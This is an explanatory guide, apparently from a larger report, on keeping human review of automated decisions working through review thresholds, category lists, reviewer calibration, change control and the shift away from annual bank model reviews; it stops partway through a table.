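# Keeping human review of automated decisions in working order: annual reviews, reviewer retraining and control of model changes

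## What is decision review, and why does it need upkeep?

Decision review means having people check decisions that a computer model has made or recommended about individual cases. Insurers use it for claims, banks for loan applications, employers for job applicants and public agencies for benefits. Usually the model settles the cases that look clear and people examine the rest. Before launch, the organisation decides which cases go to a person, what that person should look for and who may change the result. This arrangement can later stop working, with nothing on screen to show it, when the economy shifts, experienced staff leave or the supplier releases a new version of the model.

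An automated decision system is a model, together with the rules around it, that makes or recommends decisions about individual cases. Some regulators use a narrower definition. The draft *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), limits "automated decision-making" to decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect and no meaningful human involvement. A decision falls outside that definition if a loan officer genuinely weighs the model's recommendation. The officer's training can still become outdated, though, so a discussion of upkeep needs the broader definition.

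### One claim, from form to file

In an invented example, an agency decides 10,000 benefit claims a month. About 2% of its automatic decisions are wrong. Claims with a predicted error probability above about 3% go to people, and the model's output settles the rest at once.

One claimant is a cleaner whose hours vary from week to week. The cleaner fills in a form, and the agency adds wage and rent records. The model uses these inputs to produce a recommended decision, in this case a refusal, and a score, which is the estimated probability that the recommendation is wrong, in this case 5%. The score is useful only if, among many claims with a score of 5%, about five recommendations in a hundred turn out to be wrong. Score calibration is how well the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies.

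The system next compares the case with the review threshold, the score or risk level at which a case goes to a person instead of ending in an automatic decision. The agency's threshold is a 3% predicted chance of error, so the cleaner's claim joins the review queue. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) describes a similar method with two cutoffs on one score: the system accepts cases above the upper cutoff, rejects cases below the lower one and sends the rest to people. A 3% limit on predicted error is equivalent to setting two such cutoffs. If *p* is the probability that a claimant qualifies, a grant is wrong with probability 1 − *p* and a refusal with probability *p*, so the system grants when *p* is at least 97%, refuses when *p* is at most 3% and sends everything between to review.

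The file goes to a reviewer, a person who checks the model's decision and has the authority to change it, not just confirm it. The reviewer opens the payslips, finds that the model treated a one-off back payment as regular income, and reverses the refusal. This reversal is an override, a reviewer's decision to change or reject the model's output. The reviewer also selects "income misread" from a menu of reasons. The menu is part of the agency's taxonomy, its list of categories for decision types, risk levels, errors and reasons for overrides.

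The agency then issues its final decision and pays the claim. Had the score been 1%, the agency would have sent the refusal before any person saw it, and the cleaner's remedy would have been an appeal. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), also a draft, distinguishes "human involvement", which happens before a decision is made, from "human intervention", which happens afterwards, when the affected person asks for it. Neither may be token. A reviewer who takes up a challenge should have the data that the system used and any new evidence from the claimant.

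The last part of decision review is the record. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026), a proposal for human control over software that labels an organisation's data, treats the review threshold as a governance decision in its own right. It calls for the threshold to have a named owner and to be copied into every record it affects. For the cleaner's claim, the file would hold the model version, the score, the 3% threshold, the override, the reason for it and the result of any appeal. Without the threshold, an auditor two years later could not work out why this claim went to a person and a neighbour's did not.

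Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to estimate the probability that a request for an advance on a benefit payment is fraudulent. According to *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public DWP record from December 2025, high-risk requests go to an employee, who decides whether to pay, and claimants can appeal in the usual way. The department mixes in requests from a control group, gives the employee no risk rating and does not disclose that a model made the referral, so the employee cannot rely on a score. DWP states that the model does no automated decision-making, yet the same record compares payment times with those of requests "approved automatically". A model that selects requests for scrutiny also affects the requests it does not select.

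### Correcting a decision and correcting the process

The override corrected one claim but did not change the model, which will misread the next back payment in the same way. To prevent that, someone has to find out why the system keeps making this kind of error, and then change the model, the categories, the threshold or the training.

Public agencies knew both routes to accuracy before they had models. Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, contrast the court-like hearing, which gives each person procedural rights, with quality assurance, through which an agency manages the accuracy of its decisions internally. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sort human roles by what they cause. A "gate" is a person whose approval is required for a decision. A "switch" is a person who can stop or alter a process that otherwise runs by itself. Someone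 who inspects last week's logs can affect only later decisions. People can also exert control by setting limits in advance. Nobody can step in during a car's emergency braking, but a person can set the distance that triggers it and adjust that distance after seeing how the braking went. A review threshold is this kind of limit. The agency's reviewers are gates for the claims that reach them, and whoever resets the 3% figure controls claims that no reviewer will open.

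To review the process, the agency needs information that the reviewers' daily work cannot supply. Reviewers can override decisions only on claims above the threshold. Below it, the agency learns of mistakes mainly through appeals, and claimants who have wrongly received money have little reason to appeal. To know that 2% of its automatic decisions are wrong, the agency needs an audit sample of randomly chosen cases, including automatically decided ones, that staff check in full. In a sample of 400 automatic decisions, it would expect about eight errors, but chance could easily produce anything from three to fourteen, so the agency could hardly distinguish a steady 2% error rate from a rise to 3% using one such sample.

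The United States has sampled unemployment benefits in this way since the 1980s. According to the US Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*, every state draws random samples of payments and denials each week, and investigators reconstruct each claim from verified data. Each year, most states check at least 480 payments, and the ten with the smallest workloads check at least 360. States also check 150 of each of three kinds of denial. Investigators code each error by its cause, the party responsible and the point in the process where it was detected. This taxonomy lets staff trace many separate errors to one source.

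Checking a sample of decisions does not remove the need for appeals. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, points out in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that sampling checks past decisions, so the harm may already have happened, and that people outside the sample may live with errors that nobody has noticed. In the ICO's view, a spot check also does not satisfy the right to human intervention, because the claimant does not start it. Appeals can also inform the review of the process. The ICO warns that if reviewers regularly change decisions that people challenge, the system may have a fault that needs fixing.

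### Four parts that go out of date

Drift is gradual change in the cases, the model's accuracy or the reviewers' standards. It rarely triggers an alarm. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde observe in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) that a model's performance may decline while processor load and memory use stay normal. Drift can affect the taxonomy, the thresholds, the reviewers and the model, each in a different way.

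The taxonomy becomes outdated when new kinds of cases appear that don't fit its categories. Suppose claimants begin to earn money through several delivery apps at once, and the agency's income categories are "employed", "self-employed" and "other". Some reviewers choose "employed", some choose "self-employed", and many give up and choose "other". The monthly figures then include a growing number of cases under "other", and no one can tell from them that many of the errors involve the same kind of income.

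A threshold can stop working even if nobody changes it. At launch, decisions on claims with a risk score of 2% were wrong about 2% of the time, and the agency accepted that rate for automatic decisions. Then a wave of redundancies brings in people with unfamiliar work histories, and decisions on claims with the same score are wrong 4% of the time. Reviewers should now handle these claims, but the system still decides them automatically. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a paper on models that can decline to decide, makes the general point that once the cases shift, whether a threshold is safe depends on the risk score and on the data used to certify it.

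Reviewers also change over time. Two who finished the same course in January may disagree by autumn about whether a landlord's text message proves a tenancy, because each has settled dozens of such claims without seeing the other's decisions. Long runs of correct output also lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. Experimenters have found this bias even among specialists.

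Finally, the model learned from past claims. If the legislature raises the savings limit in April, an unchanged model will keep recommending refusals for people who now qualify. One remedy is to retrain the model on newer cases, as DWP does when performance drops significantly or when a fairness assessment finds statistical disparities. But retraining changes the model's behaviour, so it creates work for everyone who had adapted to the old version.

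### Three routines and how they depend on one another

Staff maintain the taxonomy and the thresholds through scheduled review. They compare both with recent audit samples, overrides and appeals at fixed intervals, often once a year, a practice that comes from banking. In the invented agency, they would open the files under "other", find the people who earn money through delivery apps and give them a category. They would also check whether claims with a score of 2% are still wrong about 2% of the time, and move the threshold if they are not.

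Reviewers also need regular training and checks. Onboarding is the training and testing that a reviewer must pass before deciding real cases. Re-onboarding repeats all or part of it after a model change, a rule change or a long absence. Reviewer calibration takes place between the two. The organisation checks reviewers against each other and against cases with known answers, then corrects the differences. For example, the agency might give twenty reviewers the same ten files, including the one with the landlord's text message, compare their answers and settle on a rule. Reviewer calibration is unrelated to score calibration, which concerns a model's probabilities.

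The third routine, change control, is the procedure by which an organisation records, classifies, tests, approves and, if necessary, reverses changes to a system. The classification determines whether a change needs testing and approval before use. A corrected spelling in a letter template can go straight in, but a material change is large enough to require both. This approval is a sign-off, recorded by a named person or body with the power to refuse. Changes made by a supplier may also be material, since a new model version can alter the scores even when the organisation's own standard has not changed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), on models that grade text, proposes a compatibility test before deployment to address this problem.

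Replacing a model shows why none of these routines can run alone. Suppose the agency tests a new model that also reads scanned documents, and the error rate among automatic decisions falls from 2% to 1.5%. That figure supports approval even though the model underestimates the risk of error for one group of claims. It puts their risk at 2% when the actual error rate is 5%, so under the old threshold they never reach a reviewer. The model also misreads blurred rent agreements, a mistake its predecessor could not make, and the taxonomy has no code for it. Meanwhile, the reviewers still look first for misread back payments, which the new model handles well.

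The new model is better on average, but it has made the threshold, the categories and the training out of date on the same day. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) calls for re-evaluating human oversight at every update, since a change in the system's logic "can render previous human training obsolete". *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) describes a medical model whose update improved the overall results but pushed patients without laboratory data down the alert list. Separate thresholds then restored most of their places. The person who signs off the agency's new model therefore has to see a new threshold, new error codes and a plan for re-onboarding reviewers, along with the 1.5% figure.

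The other two routines also affect change control. Reviewers' judgments serve as the correct answers in the audit sample. If reviewers disagree about landlords' text messages, the measured error rate and any comparison between the old and new models depend partly on who reviewed which file. Thresholds also determine the reviewers' workload. An agency that lowers its threshold from 3% to 2% sends more claims to the same staff, who must either spend less time on each or let the queue grow until new colleagues finish onboarding.

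## Why review once a year, and when is a year too long?

The practice of reviewing automated decision systems every year comes from American banking. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7 or OCC 2011-12), issued in April 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), asked banks to review each of their models "at least annually but more frequently if warranted". In April 2026 the two supervisors replaced it with guidance that sets no interval. A month later Colorado repealed a yearly assessment that it had planned for a much wider group of organisations. Many organisations that set a review date today therefore have to justify it themselves.

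### What the 2011 review had to decide

The supervisors wanted the yearly review to determine whether each model was working as intended and whether the bank's existing validation was sufficient. Validation is the set of checks a bank uses to establish that a model performs as expected for the bank's purpose. The review could confirm the earlier validation work, suggest updates to it or call for additional work. If nothing important had changed, a bank could satisfy the clause by comparing the last validation report with the year's monitoring results and recording that finding.

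Full validation was a much larger job. People with no stake in the result had to examine the model's design, data and assumptions, and confirm that the inputs were still accurate and that nobody had changed the code without approval. They also had to compare the model's forecasts with actual outcomes over a period that the developers had not used to build it. The supervisors thought it "generally good practice" to repeat all of this "at some fixed interval", but they did not specify one.

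For a yearly review, staff at the invented benefit agency from the previous section would collect twelve months of audit samples, overrides and appeals, and check whether the 2% error rate and the 3% review threshold still hold. For a full revalidation, they would also reconsider the design. They might ask whether a model trained on data from people with one employer is useful for assessing people who work for four delivery apps.

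As well as the yearly review, the supervisors required banks to validate material changes when they were made and to monitor every model from its first day in use, including the cases in which staff overrode it. The yearly review was partly meant to check whether this validation and monitoring were still enough. The guidance gives no calculation to support an interval of twelve months. Its reasons for checking again after launch, such as new products, new clients and changing markets, would support nine months or eighteen just as well.

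### How banks came to revalidate every year

Over time many banks came to read the clause as requiring more than it did. In October 2025 the OCC's *Model Risk Management* reported that even small banks with simple models were carrying out full validation every year. Some had set up in-house modelling teams in case a supplier's model failed, whether or not their risks justified the expense. The OCC told community banks (those with up to $30 billion in assets) that it had never required annual validation. Its examiners would not criticise a bank solely for how often it validated its models, provided the frequency was reasonable given the bank's risks.

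The misreading was easy to make. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the covering letter sent with the full text, repeats the annual clause but omits the sentence that allowed a review simply to affirm earlier work. Immediately afterwards, it lists the elements of comprehensive validation. A compliance officer who read only the letter could reasonably conclude that the bank had to cover every element on the list each year.

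Six months after the OCC's clarification, the agencies withdrew the 2011 text. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, the timing and frequency of validation depend on the model's purpose and method, how often and how much it changes, and the available data. Models that a bank considers immaterial may need little more than listing and some monitoring. A summary by the consultancy Patomak, *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, lists the annual review among the provisions removed.

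SR 26-2 also covers less. It excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks in several steps with little supervision. The agencies left both out because they are new and changing quickly, so banks must work out their own controls for them. The guidance also excludes simple rule-based processes with no statistical theory behind them, so a bank might treat a credit model as covered but not a rule that sends every loan above a certain sum to a person. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

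For the banks it does cover, "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote adds that supervisors may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. Supervisors therefore cannot criticise a bank just for reviewing its lending model every three years. If the neglect makes the bank's practices unsafe, they can act, but by then it may have made many bad loans.

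None of this shows that yearly review had failed to find faults. The agencies cited supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling, and the OCC complained of cost and misplaced effort. They published no comparison of banks that reviewed every year with banks that did not. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the notice that accompanied the change, the agencies also planned to ask for information about how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI. Until they issue new guidance, the systems whose suppliers change them most often have no federal model-risk guidance or review date of their own.

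### Colorado replaces a yearly assessment with notice and review on request

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have required regular reviews by employers, landlords, lenders and many others. According to Business Law Today's *Colorado Enacts Law Regulating High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems*, an organisation using a high-risk system would have had to complete an impact assessment every year, and another within ninety days of any intentional and substantial modification. An impact assessment is a written examination of what a system is for, whom it could harm and how the organisation limits that harm.

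No organisation ever had to complete one under the Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes heavy industry pressure and a federal lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, after which the state's attorney general agreed to delay enforcement. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which applies from 1 January 2027.

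The new law does not require periodic assessments. An organisation must tell people that it uses automated technology in an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation has thirty days to explain it and the technology's part in it. The person may then ask to correct wrong data and may ask for human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained for the task, have the authority to change the decision, look at the primary evidence and not simply default to the system's output. The organisation must keep records, which may include version numbers and change logs, for at least three years.

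The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, objects that the legislature removed not only the impact assessments but also the duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, the risk management programmes and the reports to the attorney general. For keeping decision review in working order, the assessments mattered most. The 2024 Act would have required someone inside the organisation to examine the whole system once a year, even if nobody had complained. The 2026 law requires a review only when someone who has been refused asks for one, starting with that person's file, and many people who wrongly lose money will never ask.

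A single request can still lead to a review of the process as well as the case. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, gives the example of a tenant with a spotless record whose landlord refuses to renew the lease because a system predicts that the tenant will miss rent. All the data about the tenant are correct, so the reviewer concludes that the system probably malfunctioned and needs an audit. If the audit confirms this, the landlord can correct the system and make the decision again.

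The attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt final rules, which may differ from the draft. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the revised October version of the human-review rule was still more prescriptive than the statute.

### Laws that still set a date

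Colorado still imposes some yearly duties. In the same session, its legislature passed a chatbot law that requires operators to send the attorney general an annual report, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The report can include any figures the attorney general needs to judge whether the operators' safeguards work.

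Article 34 of the European Union's Digital Services Act also requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year. The assessment must cover, among other things, content moderation, in which software and people decide which posts to remove. Platforms and search engines must also make an assessment before introducing any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

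Regulations that California's privacy agency adopted in 2025 require businesses to assess the risks of using automated technology for significant decisions. Businesses must review the assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change. The regulations also require them to inform people about such technology and to offer an opt-out or a human appeal. These duties start on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's law.

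California's rules cover only technology that substantially replaces human decision-making, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*. They do not apply to a business if its reviewers know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. If reviewers meet this test at launch but later start approving whatever the model recommends, the business may become subject to the rules without any change on paper. It will not find out unless someone checks how the reviewers actually work.

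The EU's AI Act sets no review interval for the systems it classifies as high-risk, which include many of those used in hiring, credit and public benefits. Article 9 requires their providers to run a risk management process throughout the system's life, with "regular systematic review and updating", but lets providers decide what counts as regular. These duties were to begin in August 2026, but in May EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) presents the postponement, like Colorado's repeal, as a sign of worry about overregulation.

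### Dates, triggers and continuous monitoring

An organisation that can choose when to review its system can set a date, name the events that will start a review, or monitor the results continuously.

A review on a fixed date takes place even if nobody suspects a problem. The Federal Reserve and OCC explained in 2011 why staff may not suspect one. People who use a model rarely challenge a result that benefits them, and they may believe the risk is low because the results look good. Challenge is also weak where staff regard change as expensive or difficult. The regulators considered validation an important check in calm economic periods too, when loss estimates can become too optimistic. A scheduled review also catches changes that are too small to prompt one individually. An agency might reword a form in February, add a data source in May and adjust an income category in September without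 anyone thinking a review was needed, but by December the model's inputs would be noticeably different. A full year of data covers every season, which helps an agency whose claims rise each winter.

A fixed review date has no connection to when things go wrong. Staff spend as much effort on a model that has been stable for five years as on one that has changed three times since spring, which was the OCC's complaint. A system that breaks the day after its review can stay broken until the next one, a year later.

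Triggers work best for events that people can predict. If the legislature raises the savings limit in April, as in the previous section's example, an agency that reviews its model every January will discover the outdated refusals nine months late. A review that starts automatically when the law changes lets staff deal with the new limit before the first affected claim arrives.

But somebody has to know that the event has happened, and an organisation that buys its model may not hear about a new version. Colorado's law helps by requiring developers to notify the organisations using their systems of material updates within a reasonable time. Developers may do this through public release notes only if they also tell each organisation directly that the notes are out. The law does not require the organisation to take any particular action in response. Some changes also happen without an event.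 People with several delivery-app incomes joined the agency's claimants a few at a time, so nobody had a reason to call a review on any particular day.

Continuous monitoring can detect such gradual change, and a bank or agency can start it on the first day, but it may take a long time to learn whether a decision was right. An agency can establish within days whether it should have paid a benefit claim, while a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. For models that forecast far ahead, the 2011 guidance recommended early-warning measures that start soon after launch, but it did not accept them as a substitute for comparing forecasts with outcomes. Measures available immediately, such as the share of claims above the review threshold or the mix of income types, show that something has changed but not whether decisions have become worse.

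### What the delays cost

For a rough estimate, suppose for simplicity that all of the agency's 10,000 monthly decisions are automatic, and that a fault raises the error rate from 2% to 3%, adding 100 wrong decisions a month. If the fault is equally likely to begin on any day between two yearly reviews, it lasts six months on average before the next review and causes about 600 extra wrong decisions. In the worst case, it lasts the full year and causes 1,200.

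Monitoring takes time as well, because a sample needs to be large before a rise stands out from chance. Suppose the agency accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when the error rate is still 2%, and wants an 80% chance of noticing if it has risen to 3%. The corresponding cutoffs on the normal curve are 1.645 and 0.842, and the number of audited cases it needs is

*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 × √(0.03 × 0.97)) / (0.03 − 0.02)]² ≈ 1,400.

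Among 1,400 cases, the agency would expect 28 errors at the old rate and 42 at the new one, and it would treat 37 or more as a sign that the rate had risen. If staff audit 300 cases a month, they need nearly five months to reach 1,400. By then the fault has produced about 470 extra wrong decisions, only about a fifth fewer than the 600 under a yearly review. To get an answer within one month, the agency would need about nine people auditing full time, at an hour per file.

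The size of the fault matters a great deal. The table repeats the calculation for a smaller and a larger rise.

| Error rate after the fault | Audited cases needed | Time at 300 a month | Extra wrong decisions by then | Extra wrong decisions in six months, the average wait for a yearly review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | about 5,200 | 17 months | 870 | 300 |
| 3% | about 1,400 | 4.7 months | 470 | 600 |
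| 4% | about 390 | 1.3 months | 260 | 1,200 |

Sampling decisions reveals a large fault much sooner than an annual review does. But sampling can miss a small fault for more than a year, and that fault can do more total harm than a large one, because a rise in errors that is half as large does half the harm each month but takes roughly four times as many cases to detect.

The last column makes the yearly review look more effective than it is, because it assumes that the review finds every fault. A team that only adds up the year's audit results may miss some. At 300 audits a month, it has 3,600 cases and would expect 72 errors in a normal year. It would need about 86 before it could reasonably call the total a rise. A fault that raised the error rate to 3% three months ago brings the expected total only to 81, so the team would have about a 30% chance of noticing it. The team does better if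 it looks at the latest months separately and reads the files behind the errors. If twelve errors all involve delivery-app income, for example, that could point to a fault even when the yearly total looks normal.

More frequent testing also produces more false alarms. Suppose the agency tests each month's 300 cases separately and raises an alarm at eleven errors or more. Each month, the test then has a 29% chance of catching a rise in the error rate to 3%, so catching it takes three to four months on average. But the same rule gives a false alarm in about 4% of normal months, so about two normal years in five would contain at least one. If staff investigate a few alarms and find nothing, they may start to ignore them.

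The sample size needed hardly depends on how many decisions the organisation makes. An insurer that settles a million claims a month also needs about 1,400 audited cases to detect a rise in errors from 2% to 3%. That rise causes 10,000 extra wrong decisions every month, so the insurer has far more reason to collect those cases quickly than to wait for the annual review. An employer that makes a hundred hiring decisions a month would need fourteen months to collect as many cases, even if it checked every decision. Counting errors would reveal the problem too late, so the employer has to rely on triggers and careful reading of individual files.

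In a simple model, a review costs the organisation as much as *C* wrong decisions, faults arise *λ* times a month on average, and each fault adds *h* wrong decisions a month until the next review finds and repairs it. With *T* months between reviews, the average monthly cost is *C*/*T* for the reviews plus *λhT*/2 for the undetected faults. The total is lowest when *T* = √(2*C*/(*λh*)), so a year is too long if this value is less than 12.

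With one fault a year and 100 extra wrong decisions a month, a yearly interval is best for the agency only if it considers the burden of a review equal to the harm of 600 wrong decisions. If it considers the burden equal to 150, it should review every six months. Because of the square root, an organisation with four times as many decisions and otherwise the same figures should review twice as often. Nobody will know *λ* precisely, but a log of past faults gives a first estimate. An organisation that found three faults last year has grounds for a shorter interval than one that looked properly for five years and found none.

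### Combining the three

The three methods miss different faults, which is the main argument for using all of them. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix H*, part of an assessment framework that a US policy organisation wrote for justice agencies, combines a date with triggers. Systems that pose a substantial risk need reassessment every year. In addition, the vendor should return at once for a new, full assessment if any of five things happens:

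- an update changes the system's core functions, learning processes or decision logic;
- the agency applies the system to new uses or new groups of people;
- there is evidence of unexpected behaviour, systematic errors or declining performance;
- someone identifies bias, disparate impact or a constitutional problem;
- relevant laws, policies or human rights conditions change.

An agency can learn of a software update, a new use or a new law from the notices it receives, but declining performance and bias trigger a review only if someone is already measuring them. An organisation that adopts the list of triggers without an audit sample will in practice have only the yearly review to protect it against gradual decline, with all the delay worked out above.

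The Council's demand for a full assessment after every trigger may also be too burdensome. If a minor update requires the same assessment as a serious bias finding, staff have a reason to decide that the update didn't really change the decision logic. The 2011 bank guidance was more flexible about its yearly review, which could start with a short check of whether more work was necessary. The same approach would suit triggers. Someone would check within a few days what the event had affected, and the organisation would then decide whether to correct a threshold, create a new set of categories or carry out a complete revalidation.

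A workable schedule for the benefit agency might start with the 300 monthly audits, which staff examine both month by month and as a running total. A supplier's update, a change in benefit law or an alarm from the audits would trigger a short review immediately. Every six or twelve months, depending on the cost of a review and how many faults the last ones found, a team that does not run the system would read the accumulated errors, overrides and appeals to check whether the audits and triggers had missed anything. Where a vendor supplies the model, the Council advises negotiating these duties into the contract. At a minimum, it wants the agency to discuss in advance which events require reassessment and how the agency will get the data.

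## How do you tell that the categories need revising?

Categories need revising when reviewers can no longer sort cases into them reliably. More cases end up under "other", similar cases get different labels, some labels go unused, and a new law or a new kind of income has no label. Staff can find most of these signs in records they already keep, especially the override log, but they first need to separate four lists that organisations often confuse.

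### Four lists with different uses

| Taxonomy | Entries at the invented benefit agency | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Decision types | grant, refuse, reduce, suspend | which rules apply, what the letter must explain and how the claimant can appeal |
| Risk levels | low, medium, high | how much checking a case or a model gets |
| Error types | income misread, wrong household size | which part of the process staff repair |
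| Reasons for overrides | income misread, new evidence, rule has changed | where staff start looking for a cause |

The lists of override reasons and error types are easy to confuse because "income misread" appears on both. The override reason is one reviewer's opinion, formed while working through a queue, whereas the error type is an auditor's finding after checking the whole claim. An override doesn't always mean the recommendation was wrong, since the claimant may have sent new evidence, and an error can occur without an override when a reviewer wrongly confirms a refusal.

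Counting overrides as errors can be misleading. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examines 496 cases in which primary care providers overrode a computer's warning about a drug interaction. Their most common reason, in 43.9% of cases, was "will monitor as recommended". Providers who choose that reason accept the warning but prescribe the drug anyway.

Mistakes in risk levels are harder to notice. Under the 2026 bank guidance from the Federal Reserve and OCC, a model's materiality depends on its purpose and on how much of the bank's business relies on its output. If a bank rates a lending model's risk too low, it checks the model less and is less likely to discover the mistake.

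The EU's public database of content moderation decisions keeps such lists apart. According to the European Commission's *API and Schema*, platforms report in separate fields what they did, whether the content was illegal or only broke their terms, what kind of violation it was, and how far the decision was automated. A researcher can therefore count scam posts that software removed without counting those it only demoted.

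### Reading the override log

*AI Decision Review Guidelines* is a template for security analysts who check how an AI system handles alerts. Under this template, analysts log each correction with the system's decision and confidence, the corrected outcome, the reason for the change, their own confidence and any context the system lacked. Someone then checks the log for trends every week or month.

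Real logs often contain few useful reasons. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers about 4.2 million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. Staff gave no reason for 37.7% of them, and for another 43.3% they chose "physician approved override", which hardly explains why. They typed an explanation in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "Gjgfh". An agency that wants better reasons probably needs a short menu of options, and reviewers need to see that somebody reads their answers.

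In its version of the 2011 bank guidance, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another US bank supervisor, treated overrides as evidence that a model had limitations or was not working as intended. It asked banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track whether they improved results. It said that a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved results, was often a sign that the model needed revision. The 2026 replacement does not mention overrides.

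If overrides consistently improve decisions, reviewers have information that the model lacks. Developers may be able to add it to the model. But if reviewers get it by phoning landlords, retraining the model on the same data will not replace the calls, and the overrides show that human review is working.

A high override rate is also difficult to interpret. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* cites override rates of 56.3% to 95.7% for drug interaction alerts, yet 88.4% of the doctors and other users in its survey rated their system moderately to very useful. A doctor may override an alert but still order a heart test because of it. Overrides can also be mistakes. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* classifies about a third of the overrides it examined as inappropriate.

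Suppose two teams at the agency each review 1,000 claims, including 60 where the model's recommendation is wrong. Each team overrides 50 recommendations. The first team's overrides are right 40 times and wrong 10 times, which leaves 60 − 40 + 10 = 30 errors. The second team's are right 20 times and wrong 30 times, which leaves 60 − 20 + 30 = 70. Both teams have an override rate of 5%, even though the first halved the number of errors and the second increased it.

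A low override rate can mean a good model or passive reviewers. The agency's 3% review threshold helps to distinguish the two. If the scores are accurate, more than 30 of every 1,000 recommendations that reviewers see should be wrong. If reviewers override only five of every 1,000, either the scores exaggerate the risk or the reviewers are missing at least 25 errors.

To find out whether the reviewers are passive or the model is as good as the low rate suggests, colleagues can fully check a random sample of the recommendations that reviewers accepted, without seeing the earlier answers. In a sample of 300 claims, they would expect at least seven or eight errors if the reviewers are passive, and almost none if the model is that good.

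### The yearly review, step by step

Staff first link the year's overrides, appeals, complaints and incidents to the claims they concern, so that a claim with both an override and a complaint counts once. They then add the errors from the audit sample.

Next they measure the share of cases under "other", by month and by reviewer, and read the notes to find out why it is large. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) analysed 630 million records that eight platforms sent to the EU database in the second half of 2025. Meta gave "other" as the content type in more than 75% of its records, and all of those were about accounts. The list of content types has entries for text, images and video but none for accounts. Pinterest used "other" for every record and described 99.7% of them as a "Pin", although a pin may be an image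 or a video. A new category for accounts would help with Meta's records, while Pinterest needs to use the existing categories.

Staff then look for pairs of categories that reviewers confuse. Two reviewers code the same 200 files separately, and a colleague counts how often they disagree on each pair of labels. The count might show, for example, that 18 of 30 disagreements were between "employed" and "self-employed", which an overall agreement score would not show.

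The UN Statistics Division's *Best Practice Guidelines for Developing International Statistical Classifications* (2022) require categories that do not overlap and that together cover every case. People must also be able to tell the categories apart using the information available. If a courier's file contains no contract, a clearer definition of "self-employed" will not help much, so the agency has to ask for the contract or merge the two categories it cannot tell apart.

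Reviewing past cases won't turn up a rule that takes effect next month, so someone must also read new legislation and ask reviewers what new kinds of cases they have started to see. In July 2025, the European Commission revised the categories in its database to match a new regulation on transparency reports, adding "cyber violence" among other changes.

Finally, the team decides what to change. It splits a category when the cases in it need different fixes, and merges two when reviewers can't tell them apart or when the difference doesn't affect any decision. It adds a category for a recurring kind of case that fits no existing one, and removes a category that nobody uses, unless the law requires it. A rare category may be worth keeping if its cases are serious, such as payments wrongly stopped because a computer listed the claimant as dead.

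### When "other" grows from 4% to 15%

Suppose the agency's reviewers recorded 400 overrides in the last quarter of last year and chose "other" as the reason for 16 of them (4%). In the same quarter this year, they again recorded 400 overrides but chose "other" for 60 (15%). If the underlying share were still 4%, more than about 24 of the 400 would rarely fall under "other" by chance.

The number of cases matters as well as the share. If an improved model had reduced the total to 107 overrides, the same 16 cases would have made up 15% without any new problem. Who chose "other" also matters. If two of the twenty reviewers had entered most of the 60, the agency should talk to them before changing the menu.

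In this example, all the reviewers use "other" about equally often. Two colleagues read the 60 files and group them without looking at the existing codes. Of these files, 27 involve claimants with income from several delivery apps, 14 involve scanned documents that a recently updated model misread, 11 are ordinary cases of misread income, and 8 are unrelated to one another. The agency adds codes for app income and scanned documents, and reminds reviewers what "income misread" covers. It leaves the last 8 under "other", because a code for each would make the menu longer without revealing a pattern.

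Some reviewers may have put app income under "income misread", the nearest existing label, so staff recode all 400 overrides from this quarter and the 400 from the same quarter last year.

| Reason for override | Last year, old codes | Last year, new codes | This year, old codes | This year, new codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income misread | 180 | 144 | 202 | 150 |
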